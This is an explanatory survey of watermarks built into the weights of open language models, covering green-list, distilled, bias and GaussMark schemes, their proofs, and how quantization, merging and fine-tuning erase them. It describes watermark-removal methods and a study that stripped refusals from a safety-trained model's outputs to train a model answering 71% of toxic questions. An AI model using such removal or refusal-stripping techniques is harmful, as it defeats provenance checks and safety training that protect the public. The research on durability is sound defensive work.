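# Watermarks Built into the Weights of Open Language Models

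## Why must an open model carry its watermark in its weights?

A watermark for a language model is a statistical pattern in the words the model produces. Readers do not notice it, but anyone with the right key can test a text for it. Watermarks are meant to identify machine-written text, for instance when a platform looks for disinformation or a university suspects a student of cheating. The established methods suit models that run on the developer's own servers, where the developer controls every step between a user's question and the answer.

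Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (its weights), run them on their own machine and change them. Many papers call such models "open-source", and the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families are familiar examples. Once the weights are on someone else's computer, the developer's watermarking code runs only if that person chooses to run it. Researchers have therefore tried to build the watermark into the weights, so that ordinary use of the model produces watermarked text. Adding the watermark is fairly easy, but making it survive people's changes to the model is much harder.

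### How a watermark gets into text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Separate code then picks the next token. Usually it samples, meaning it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, but it can also take the most likely token every time. The code adds the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats.

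A sampling-time watermark steps in between the logits and the pick. The standard example is the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. For each new token, the sampling code does the following:

1. It feeds the previous token and a secret key into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but comes out the same every time.
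2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list gets a fixed share of the tokens, written γ, say a quarter.
3. It adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies the softmax and samples as usual.

With δ = 2, each green token's weight in the softmax grows by a factor of e², about 7.4. If all tokens were otherwise equally likely, the model would now choose a green one 71% of the time instead of 25%. But after "Barack", nearly all the probability is on "Obama", so multiplying the weights of green alternatives by 7.4 changes very little. The watermark therefore builds up where several tokens could plausibly come next. It is weak in memorised passages and computer code, where each token largely determines the next.

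Detection does not need the model. The detector takes the key, rebuilds the green list at each position from the token before it, and counts how many tokens are green. If a text of T tokens contains G green ones, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}},$$

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give.

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text written without the key will contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 6.1. A text with 90 green tokens is 6.5 standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tries. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging any text more than 4 standard deviations above the average (z > 4), which here means 75 green tokens or more. They calculate that this threshold wrongly flags about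 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. In their test, with half the vocabulary green, it caught 98.4% of marked 200-token samples. Most of the samples it missed were passages where the model had little choice of words.

(The calculation treats every token as fresh evidence, which is not quite right. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human biographer who writes the name forty times collects forty green tokens. The remedy is to count each repeated pair once.)

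### What changes when the user holds the weights

All four steps happen outside the network. The weights produce logits, and a few lines of code then change those logits to add the watermark. A user who has the weights can delete those lines, or run the model in other software without them, and sample from the original probabilities. This takes no skill and doesn't reduce the quality of the text. Many people will do it unintentionally, because they will use whatever sampling software they already have.

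Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, accordingly define a watermark for open models without any reference to sampling code. Their definition has three parts:

- a private key;
- a rule that takes the original model's weights and the key and returns a changed set of weights;
- a detector that takes a text and the key and answers yes or no.

A watermark in the weights shifts the probabilities the network itself computes. Ordinary sampling from the model therefore produces watermarked text, with no separate watermarking step that a user could skip.

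The first draft of the European Commission's code of practice on AI-generated content (2025) required signatories releasing open-weight models to encode a mark in the weights during training. The final version, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), dropped that requirement. Model providers are now only "encouraged" to watermark "at the model level", and the code defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary.

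The definition does not specify the rule for changing the weights. One option is to add secret random numbers directly to some of the parameters, as the bias watermark does at the output layer. The first general method instead changed the weights through training.

### Watermark distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) used an ordinary model with a sampling-time watermark as the teacher and a copy of that model without the watermarking code as the student. If the imitation succeeds, the student's own probabilities favour green tokens, and the teacher's detector works unchanged on the student's text.

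They tried two ways of doing this. In the simpler one, the teacher generates a large body of marked text and the student trains on it as it would on any other text. This requires only the teacher's output, so the two models can have different vocabularies.

The other way gives the student more to go on. At every position in a training text, the student has to match the teacher's entire list of next-token probabilities, as they stand after the green tokens have had their boost. The quantity that training tries to minimise is

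$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_t \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

Here x is a text from the training set D, and x with the subscript "<t" is the part of it before position t. The teacher's watermarked distribution for the next token is q, and the student's distribution, which depends on its weights θ, is p. The symbol D with subscript KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

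$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log (q_k / p_k).$$

The loss at each position is zero when the student and teacher agree, and it grows when the student gives too little probability to tokens the teacher favours. The full loss adds up these values over all positions and averages over texts. It doesn't depend on which token actually came next in x, so ordinary human writing can be used as training text.

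When Llama 2 7B was both teacher and student, how well the student learned the watermark depended heavily on how complicated the green list was. The table gives the median p-value of 200-token samples with δ = 2 and a quarter of the vocabulary green. The p-value is the chance that unwatermarked text would score at least as high, so a smaller p-value means a stronger watermark. Unwatermarked text has a median p-value of 0.5.

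| Green list depends on | Teacher (sampling-time mark) | Student matching probabilities | Student trained on marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (one fixed list) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| the previous token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| the previous two tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A single fixed list is easy to learn because the student only has to favour the same set of tokens everywhere. When the list depends on the previous token, the student must learn a separate list for every token in the vocabulary. When it depends on the previous two tokens, there is a list for every pair, and most pairs appear rarely or never in training. Five times as much training lowered the probability-matching student's figure from 0.1 to 0.012, so the obstacle seems to be a shortage of data rather than a hard limit. The watermark is still weak at 0.012, since a detector set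 to allow one false alarm in a hundred would miss more than half of those texts.

The mark also survived changes to the settings that users commonly adjust. Gu and colleagues varied the temperature (how strongly sampling favours likely tokens) and tried excluding unlikely tokens, and the signal got stronger. For the student with previous-token lists, the median p-value fell from 7 × 10⁻⁹ under plain sampling to 10⁻¹² when the code always chose the most likely token. This makes sense if the boost is now part of the model's own token probabilities, since anything that sharpens those probabilities also sharpens the boost.

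The watermark lowered text quality somewhat. Quality is usually measured by perplexity, which reflects how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 12 means, roughly, that predicting each token was as hard as choosing among 12 equally likely ones. Unmarked text from Llama 2 7B scored 11.8 when evaluated with the larger Llama 2 13B. The teacher's previous-token watermark raised this to 16.5, and the two students scored 17.6 and 19.2, so most of the increase came from the strong boost used in the teacher's watermark. With a weaker boost (δ = 1), the probability-matching student scored 13.1, but its watermark was much fainter (a median p-value of 0.007).

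Perplexity is a rough measure of quality because repetitive text is easy to predict and therefore scores well. In the same experiments, one setting of a different watermark, due to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, scored 6.5, apparently far better than the unmarked model, but about a third of the three-token sequences in its text were duplicates.

The watermark learned through distillation disappeared when Gu and colleagues trained their marked models further on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. The probability-matching student had already been trained on OpenWebText texts during distillation, but its target then was the teacher's tilted probabilities. In the further training, its target was the words people had actually written, which have no tilt towards green, so it lost the tilt it had learned. An attacker can remove the watermark this way without knowing the key,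 or even that there is a watermark.

### Edits to the model and edits to the text

Gu and colleagues suggested that a fragile mark might still serve for models that users are unlikely to train further, such as finished chat models. That is a fairly thin hope. Gloaguen and colleagues point to almost 200,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads, as evidence that people use open models largely by editing them and passing the results on. From the research literature and the site's popular models they picked out four common kinds of modification:

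- **Quantization** stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4, so that a large model fits into the memory of an ordinary computer. Every weight moves a little, to the nearest value the coarser format allows.
- **Pruning** sets some of the weights to zero to save memory. The usual methods choose the weights whose loss least disturbs the network's internal computations on a sample of text.
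- **Merging** combines the weights of two or more models by some form of averaging, in the hope of getting the skills of each. If only one of them carries a watermark, the average dilutes it.
- **Fine-tuning** is further training on new data, for instance to teach a model medicine or to turn it into a chat assistant. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while the cheaper and very popular LoRA method trains only a small added set.

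Most people who modify an open model have no interest in watermarks. A watermark is *durable* if it can still be detected in text from the modified model.

Durability differs from *robustness*, an older requirement that a watermark survive edits to the text after the model has written it, such as swapped words, deletions and paraphrase. Green-list marks withstand such edits reasonably well. In a strict version of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme, half the vocabulary is green and red tokens are banned. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way still leaves 600 green tokens and a z-score of 6.3. The distilled marks of Gu and colleagues also held up when random edits hit 20 to 30% of the tokens. These results don't measure durability, because edited text still contains the tokens that weren't changed, but a model that has lost its preference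 for green tokens will no longer write marked text.

The natural measure for both properties is the detection rate, the share of marked texts that the detector flags. It is only meaningful alongside the false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts flagged by mistake, because lowering the threshold raises both. If the detector checked a million human-written essays, a false positive rate of 1% would lead to 10,000 false accusations. A threshold of z = 4 lowers the rate to 3 in 100,000, which would lead to about 30.

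### What a detected mark shows

If a detector with a very low false positive rate flags a text, we can reasonably conclude that the text came from the watermarked model or a model derived from it. This doesn't identify who wrote the prompt or make the developer the author, because anyone can download the model and generate as much marked text as they like, including text the developer would never have allowed on its own service.

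"Descendant" must also include models trained on the original's output. Gu and colleagues collected answers from a safety-trained chat model with a green-list watermark, removed the refusals, and trained a different model, Alpaca-7B, on the rest. The new model gave harmful answers to 71% of a set of toxic questions, while the original had given none, and these harmful answers carried the original's watermark with a median p-value of 0.002. This kind of forgery threatens the reputation of a company that serves its model from its own machines. Gloaguen and colleagues do not consider it a fundamental problem for open models, arguing that a forger can more easily jailbreak the released model and use it to generate harmful watermarked text directly.

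## Can a watermark be proved impossible to remove?

A watermark can be proved impossible to remove only against some adversaries. Anyone who can train a good language model of their own can use it instead of the watermarked one, and no change to the released weights can prevent this. A proof must therefore assume limits on what the adversary knows or can do, and its usefulness depends on how realistic those limits are.

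Someone who can't train a good model may still be able to remove the watermark from its output. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that an adversary can remove any watermark from a text with two tools. One judges whether a text answers the prompt as well as the original did. The other makes small random changes that fairly often preserve quality and, repeated many times, can lead to most of the good answers. The adversary keeps making changes and rejects any that lower the quality. Because false positives have to be rare, marked texts can be only a small part of the good answers, so a long enough random walk among the good answers will almost certainly end at an unmarked one. The adversary doesn't need the key, and the new text doesn't have to mean the same as the original, since a different essay that would get the same grade is just as useful.

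Zhang and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B, using a small model to replace short stretches of text. The average z-score of the green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6. In GPT-4's comparisons, successfully attacked texts scored only slightly worse than the originals (an average of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1).

This attack must be repeated for each text, but an adversary who removes the watermark from the weights only has to do it once. The theory of watermarks for open models is mostly about preventing removal from the weights.

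### The removability game

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, gave the first formal definition of an unremovable watermark for a neural network. They describe removal as a game:

1. The developer draws a secret key.
2. The developer takes an original model and uses the key to add the watermark.
3. The adversary receives the watermarked model and returns a modified one.
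4. The adversary wins if the detector no longer finds the mark and the modified model is still close enough in quality to the original.

The watermark is unremovable if every adversary with feasible computing time has only a negligible chance of winning. In cryptography, a negligible probability shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem gets larger. The original model in step 2 comes from a probability distribution that represents the adversary's uncertainty about that model.

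### Secret numbers in the output biases

The last layer of a language model computes each token's logit as a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, plus a constant called the token's bias. The bias doesn't depend on the preceding text, so raising it makes the token more likely in every context. In the bias watermark, the developer draws a random number for each token from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and adds it to that token's bias. The list of these numbers is the key. If ε = 0.6, adding a number one standard deviation above zero multiplies the token's softmax weight by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

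A developer who can inspect a suspect model's weights subtracts the original biases from the suspect's and takes the inner product with the key:

$$(b - b^*)\cdot\Delta = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (b_k - b^*_k)\,\Delta_k.$$

Here b is the suspect's list of biases, b* is the original list, Δ is the key and n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For the released model, b − b* equals Δ, so the result is a sum of n squares, about ε²n. If the changes are unrelated to the key, positive and negative terms tend to cancel.

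The detector can check a text without access to any model. It looks up the secret number of each token in the text and adds up the numbers, counting repeated tokens only once.

Suppose a text contains 100 distinct tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary in which every token was equally suitable. If the writer had no access to the key or the marked model, the score is a sum of 100 independent secret numbers. With ε = 0.6, this sum averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √100, or 6. The watermarked model chooses tokens in proportion to e^Δ, which raises the average secret number of a chosen token from 0 to ε², or 0.36. Its text therefore scores about 36, six standard deviations above the unmarked average. With ε = 0.3, the marked score is about 9 and the standard deviation is 3, so the gap is three standard deviations. In general, the gap is ε√T standard deviations for T distinct tokens,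 so halving ε requires four times as many tokens for the same confidence.

Real text scores lower because the model has less freedom. Most English passages contain "the" and "of" whatever their secret numbers happen to be.

The size of each number matters as well as its sign. If the detector in this example only counted tokens with positive numbers, as a green-list detector would, it would find about 73 out of 100, compared with 50 expected by chance. That is 4.5 standard deviations above chance instead of 6. The counting detector also caught significantly fewer marked texts in Christ and colleagues' experiments.

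### Why removal takes a large change

The n biases can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Embedding the watermark moves the original point a distance of about ε√n. The detector in effect places a flat boundary between the two points, perpendicular to the line joining them, and treats models on the released model's side as marked. An adversary who knew where the original was could move straight toward it and cross the boundary on the way. Without that knowledge, the adversary has n dimensions to search, and almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the correct one.

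The arithmetic is short. If the adversary adds a change u to the released biases, the detector's inner product becomes

$$(\Delta + u)\cdot\Delta \approx \varepsilon^2 n + u\cdot\Delta.$$

The adversary has to choose u without knowing Δ, so to them the last term is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation ε‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the length of the change. If the detector's threshold is half the released model's score, that term has to fall to −½ε²n. A fall of one standard deviation below the mean is enough only if ‖u‖ is at least ½εn. A smaller change can work if the term falls by more standard deviations, which is less likely. Christ and colleagues allow for a fall of the order of √(log n) standard deviations, beyond which success has negligible probability. Removal then needs a change of the order of εn/√(log n), compared with ε√n for embedding.

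With a vocabulary of 50,000 and the same threshold, an attacker needs a change about 36 times as long as the watermark to have even a one-in-a-thousand chance of removing it. Christ and colleagues measure quality by distance from the original model, so they would count a model changed that much as ruined.

They then connect the weights to the text. If a modified model still has a high inner product, the tokens it chooses have positive secret numbers on average, and with enough distinct tokens the sum will exceed the detector's threshold. (Anyone reusing the formulas should check them first. One lemma and its proof have the same ratio of constants opposite ways up, and the proof about false positives from weights reverses one of the detector's inequalities.)

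### The assumptions behind the proof

The most important assumption is that, after seeing the released biases, the adversary's uncertainty about the original ones follows a Gaussian centred on the released values, with standard deviation ε. By Bayes' rule, this holds only if the adversary knew almost nothing about the original biases beforehand. Any prior knowledge moves the centre away from the released values and towards the original ones.

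The distance between the original and altered biases is a crude measure of how much the text's quality has changed. Adding 10 to every bias puts them very far from their original values, but the model writes exactly as before because a shift common to all tokens doesn't change the softmax's output. A large change to the full stop's bias alone covers much less distance but could ruin every paragraph. Christ and colleagues partly deal with this by assuming that the adversary's changes leave the softmax's denominator about the same.

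The text result also requires enough entropy, meaning that several next tokens are often plausible. Formally, at a fixed share of positions, all the tokens with significant probability must be roughly equally likely. This is a demanding condition for ordinary prose. Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, describe the theory as "partially rigorous" and object that this condition and the one about the denominator are hard to verify.

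Finally, the text theorem covers only an adversary who changes the output biases and leaves the other weights alone. Christ and colleagues argue informally that someone who found a successful change elsewhere could use the resulting model to work out equivalent changes to the biases, but they leave a formal treatment to future work. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to fine-tuning, merging or most other changes people make to open models.

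### Experiments on OPT

Christ and colleagues tested the scheme on two models from Meta's OPT family, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The models wrote stories, essays and computer code of up to 300 tokens. With ε at 0.5 or more, the text detector caught at least 80% of the smaller model's responses at false positive rates of 1% and 5%. The researchers excluded responses with fewer than 20 distinct tokens from this test.

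The removal attack added further Gaussian noise to the biases of the larger model, with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 5 times ε. Another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored the text's quality out of 100, and unmarked text averaged 59.9.

- With noise equal to ε, the detection rate stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more.
- With noise of twice ε, quality fell to zero at ε = 1, where the detector still caught at least half of the responses.
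- With noise of five times ε, quality was close to zero from ε = 0.6 upwards. The model repeated itself so much that most responses had fewer than 20 distinct tokens, and detection failed.

These results agree with the theorem, but random noise is close to the weakest attack available. It is as likely to push the biases further from their original values as back towards them, so on average it leaves the inner product unchanged. The experiments test an adversary who knows nothing, which is the case the theorem already covers.

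The guarantee is also weak for texts of the length people would typically use. Christ and colleagues give the chance of missing a marked text as at most exp(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. They acknowledge that with ε = 0.3 this bound is meaningless below about 125 distinct tokens, and that the vast majority of their responses had fewer than 100. Even at 125, the detector could miss 36% of marked texts and still satisfy the bound.

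### When the adversary knows the original

Many popular models have no biases in their output layer. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenMarkX* that Hugging Face's standard code defines the output layers of Llama, Qwen and Mistral without them. To watermark one of these models, a developer has to add a list of biases. Anyone who looks at the file will see the list and know that the original values were all zero. Deleting it restores the original model exactly. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to these models because its main assumption is false for them.

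OPT's output layer doesn't seem to have biases either. Hugging Face's documentation for OPT describes a setting that turns biases on or off in the attention layers, not the output layer. OPT's code descends from Meta's fairseq toolkit, whose standard output layer has no bias. If the released OPT models also have none there, Christ and colleagues added their secret numbers to zeros, and an attack that set the biases back to zero would have succeeded every time.

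A developer could train a model with output biases from the start, so that the original biases were not zero, which would help but probably not enough. Christ and colleagues assume that the adversary doesn't know what good text looks like, arguing that someone who did could train a new model. But estimating 50,000 biases takes far less knowledge than training billions of weights. An adversary could freeze the rest of the model and fit only the biases to a large collection of ordinary writing, which would tend to undo any token preferences that people don't share.

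Every scheme that adds secret noise to weights also depends on keeping the original weights secret. Anyone who has both versions can subtract one from the other to recover the key, or just use the original. Xue and colleagues therefore assume that the owner releases only the marked weights. A developer can't meet that condition if it has already published the unmarked model. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's open model and watermarks the result is also vulnerable, because the public base model is a good approximation of the unmarked weights.

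### Moving the noise into the inner weights

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) avoids the conspicuous bias by adding a small Gaussian random number to each weight in one existing matrix inside the network. Every model of this type has such matrices, so there is no added part to delete, and their original values are neither zero nor easy to guess.

Detection is harder, because an inner weight has no token of its own. Block and colleagues use the gradient of the text's log-probability, which gives, for each weight, how much a small increase would raise or lower the probability of that text. If the text came from the marked model, the key should tend to point in the same direction as the gradient. The test statistic is

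$$\psi = \frac{\xi \cdot g}{\sigma\,\|g\|},$$

where ξ is the key, σ the standard deviation of its entries, g the gradient and ‖g‖ its length. The detector computes g from the text and its prompt, with the chosen weights at their original values.

The bias watermark's text score is closely related to this one. If the chosen weights were the output biases, the inner product in the numerator would be the sum of the secret numbers of all the tokens in the text, minus the sum expected from the original model.

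For text written without the key or the marked model, ψ follows a standard normal distribution exactly, because the gradient of a given text has a fixed direction and a Gaussian key has the same distribution along every direction. A threshold of 1.64 therefore gives a false positive rate of 5%, and 3.09 gives 0.1%, whether a person or another model wrote the text. The proof assumes almost nothing about the language model except that its probabilities vary smoothly with the weights. This guarantee is stronger than that of the green-list calculation, which treats the tokens as independent evidence.

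Block and colleagues have a weaker guarantee for detecting marked text. Their proof covers a simplified model whose logits depend linearly on the weights, and they argue that real networks behave roughly this way when the weights change only slightly. In an idealised version, the chance of missing marked text falls exponentially with the number of weights that carry noise. When the noise is too large, the linear approximation no longer holds, and detection got worse in their experiments.

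The watermark had little effect on quality. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the watermarked Llama 3.1 8B answered 61.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% for the original. The watermarked Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5 Mini scored slightly higher than their originals. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o preferred the watermarked Llama's answers 45% of the time, just below the 46% to 54% range it gave when comparing the original Llama with itself.

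GaussMark's main drawbacks are in detection and tuning. It generally needs longer texts than several sampling-time watermarks. Phi-3.5 Mini, whose answers are more predictable, was the hardest of the three models to watermark. The detector has to run the original model forwards and backwards over each text, so a developer can't share the detector without also sharing the original weights, which must stay secret. In principle the detector also needs the prompt, though wrong or missing prompts had little effect in the tests. For each new model, the developer has to use trial and error to find a layer, a matrix and a noise level that give reliable detection without hurting quality.

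Block and colleagues' guarantees cover false positives, detection and random edits to the text, but not removal by someone who changes the weights. Part of the earlier proof might carry over. Christ and colleagues' geometric argument works for any list of real numbers, so under the same assumptions it would apply to detecting GaussMark by inspecting the weights. The assumption that an adversary can't guess the weights is also more plausible for the inner weights than for the output biases. But this wouldn't prove that the mark stays detectable in the text, because changes elsewhere in the network can alter how the noisy matrix affects what the model writes. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that both marks weaken when users fine-tune the model.

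### Attempts to weaken the assumptions

Abdalla and Vershynin, at the University of California, Irvine, try to base their guarantee on computational difficulty instead of the adversary's ignorance. They too add Gaussian noise to the logits, but they shift its centre slightly, up or down at random, on a small secret set of tokens. If a well-known conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can learn that set from the little data an adversary has. They also assume less about the text, only that the most likely token isn't too dominant on average.

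Abdalla and Vershynin's scheme draws fresh noise for every token. A fixed set of weights can't do that, so some code has to add the noise during sampling, and a user with the weights can leave that code out. The scheme's detection and removal guarantees also don't yet both apply at realistic text lengths and vocabulary sizes. With the paper's constants and a 1% false positive rate, the detection theorem applies only to texts of more than about 50 million tokens, even in the most favourable case, while the removal result requires the text to have far fewer tokens than the vocabulary. Abdalla and Vershynin did not try to optimise the constants, so the text length needed for detection is presumably much lower.

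Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, make no assumption about what the adversary knows. They study a watermark in the output layer whose detector compares how probable a text is under the marked and original models, and they ask how much evidence a change to the model can destroy. Their answer depends on the spread of the change, which is the gap between the largest and smallest amounts it adds to any token's logit. If the watermark's own logit shifts have spread D and the user's changes have spread R, the expected evidence per token falls by at most

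$$D \tanh(R/4).$$

This holds at each position, no matter which weights the user altered or why. But the result they derive for whole texts turned out to guarantee nothing. For eight models, two unmodified and six altered, they calculated an upper limit on the share of marked texts the detector would miss, and every limit was 100%. In measurements, the detector missed 5.2% and 14.6% of marked texts from the two unmodified models, at a threshold that keeps false positives to 1% or less.

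A guarantee is hard to give partly because the worst possible change does much more damage than a typical one of the same size. A change to the logits with a spread of about 0.4, aimed precisely against the watermark, would be enough to halve the evidence at a typical position. Yet when Llama 2 7B's weights were stored in 8 bits, the logits changed by an average spread of 1.8 and the detection rate stayed at 94.8%. A useful guarantee would therefore have to rule out changes aimed against the watermark, which again requires an assumption about what the adversary knows.

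## Which changes to a model erase its watermark?

Fine-tuning damages a watermark more than any other common change to an open model. Quantization does almost no damage, moderate pruning does little, and merging weakens the watermark more when unmarked models make up a larger share of the merge.

Much of the evidence comes from Gloaguen and colleagues, who tested the changes ordinary users make to models. Christ and colleagues had tested random noise, which nobody adds to a model they want to use, and Gu and colleagues had tried only fine-tuning on broad web text. A watermark is meant to cover everything the model writes. If the usual ways of adapting a model remove it, much of the text in circulation will be unmarked even if nobody attacks the watermark. Ordinary changes are also the easier test, since a mark that can't survive them is unlikely to survive deliberate attempts to remove it.

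### The durability test

Gloaguen and colleagues put each watermark into Llama 2 7B, made one type of change to the watermarked model, and had it continue the first 50 tokens of each of 100 news articles. They ran the detector on the 200-token continuations, with a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unwatermarked texts. They also measured perplexity with Llama 3 8B to check that the changed model still wrote reasonable text. The table gives the detection rates for three of the watermarks.

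| Change to the marked model | Distilled green-list mark | Bias watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| quantization to 4 bits (three methods) | 98–99% | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| pruning half the weights (three methods) | 98–100% | not tested | 91–97% |
| equal merge with the original model | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 94% | 86% |
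| full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
| full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |

Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that a false positive rate of 5% is too high for practical use, and say they chose it because current marks are weak. With samples of only 100 texts, a measured rate of 50% could also easily be ten points too high or too low, so the large drops in the table are real, but many of the smaller differences between schemes may not be.

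A second sampling-time watermark, also distilled into the model, did worse throughout. Its detector caught 81% of the model's texts before any change, 15% after an equal-weight merge and 9% after 500 steps of full fine-tuning.

### Compression

Quantization and pruning methods are designed to keep the smaller model's behaviour as close as possible to the larger one's, so they also preserve the watermark, which is part of that behaviour. The rounding errors are also unrelated to the key, so in the geometric picture behind the bias watermark, they move the model almost perpendicular to the direction that would remove the mark.

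When Gloaguen and colleagues pruned more than half of the model's weights, its text became too poor to be worth testing.

The result for quantization mostly holds at a stricter threshold. In *OpenStamp*'s tests of the same three marks on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with a 1% false positive rate, storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits changed the detection rate by about four percentage points at most. The newer weight-level watermark in *MarkTune* (2025) is an exception. At the same false positive rate, 8-bit quantization lowered its detection rate from 96% to 75%, and pruning a fifth of the weights lowered it to 84%. A mark can weaken considerably before a detector with a lenient threshold misses it, so the near-perfect scores in the table may hide some damage.

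### Merging

Gloaguen and colleagues merged each marked model with the original using spherical interpolation (SLERP), a popular method that follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{marked}} + \frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{original}}.$$

Here t is the share given to the original model, and Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights. When the angle is small, as it is between a model and a lightly trained copy, merging gives almost the same result as a plain average. An equal merge keeps about half of what distillation changed, and the detector caught half of the texts. When the original model's share was 70%, the detector caught 17%, and at 90% it caught 4%, which is no better than chance.

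The bias watermark's 93% is partly due to this formula. The original Llama 2 has no output biases, so the secret numbers are merged with a list of zeros, which has no direction. Gloaguen and colleagues set the angle to 90 degrees in such cases. An equal merge then multiplies the secret numbers by sin 45°, or 0.71, whereas a plain average would halve them. This reduces their standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.42. In the idealised example of 100 distinct tokens, marked text would still score 4.2 standard deviations above unmarked text, compared with 3 after a plain average.

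Anyone who merges this model with an ordinary Llama 2 can remove the watermark by leaving out the added list of biases. For this reason, Gloaguen and colleagues say that the scheme isn't durable on current architectures and that they included it for completeness.

Merging a watermarked model with its unmarked original weakens the watermark more than the merges most users would do. People usually merge models from the same family, and if the developer has published only the marked version, every member of the family descends from it. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of merge on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, keeping the marked model's share of the final weights equal. Merging with the original gave a lower detection rate than chains of merges among marked models and their fine-tuned descendants in 93% of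 the settings compared. In the same study, an equal merge with the original cut GaussMark's detection rate from 89% to 34% at a 1% false positive rate.

The effect of merging also depends on the method. TIES, another popular method, keeps the largest changes to the weights instead of averaging all of them. After an equal TIES merge with the original model, the detector still identified 80% of English texts carrying the distilled green-list mark.

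### Fine-tuning

Each fine-tuning step on web text used 32 passages of 512 tokens, so 500 steps used about 8 million tokens. That is a small amount of training for a language model, but it reduced the detection rates of all three watermarks to below 50%.

As in Gu and colleagues' earlier experiment, training on unmarked text gradually weakens the model's preference for green tokens. The perplexity of the model with the distilled watermark fell from 6.6 to 5.7 over the first 500 steps, so the text became more fluent as the watermark faded.

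LoRA did less damage, but the test favored two of the three marks. Gloaguen and colleagues added LoRA weights only to the attention layers. The bias watermark is in the output layer and GaussMark's noise is in a feed-forward layer, so the training could not change either one directly.

After 2,500 steps of LoRA on web text, detection of the bias watermark fell from 98% to 62%. The secret numbers were all still in the weights, where a developer with access could have found them, but the attention layers had apparently learned to offset their effect on the text. Christ and colleagues' theorem about text doesn't cover this situation. *OpenStamp* reports that every mark faded when LoRA was applied to all the main layers, including the output layer.

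Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Mark Your LLM*, a study of distilled marks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They report p-values instead of detection rates. For single texts from Llama 2 with the green-list mark (distilled by matching probabilities), the p-value was 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ before any change. It rose to 0.3 after full training on a million samples of web text, close to the 0.5 expected of unmarked text, but only to 0.03 after LoRA training on the same data. A p-value of 0.03 would be just low enough to count as a detection at a 5% threshold, which fits the 52% detection rate that Gloaguen and colleagues measured for this mark after 2,500 LoRA steps.

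Collecting more text from the same model didn't help detection much after full training. Xu and colleagues' detector told the model's texts from human ones with 98% accuracy before that training and 53% afterwards, when guessing would give 50%.

Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of training on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Many chat models go through this stage, often by reinforcement learning, but Gloaguen and colleagues skipped it because users of open models did it much less often than ordinary fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues first trained the marked Llama 2 to follow instructions, which raised the p-value to 0.008, and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which raised it to 0.04. When they used LoRA for both stages, the p-value stayed below one in a million. The preference stage therefore weakened the mark further, but much less than training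 on web text did. Neither study tested the kind of reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason through problems.

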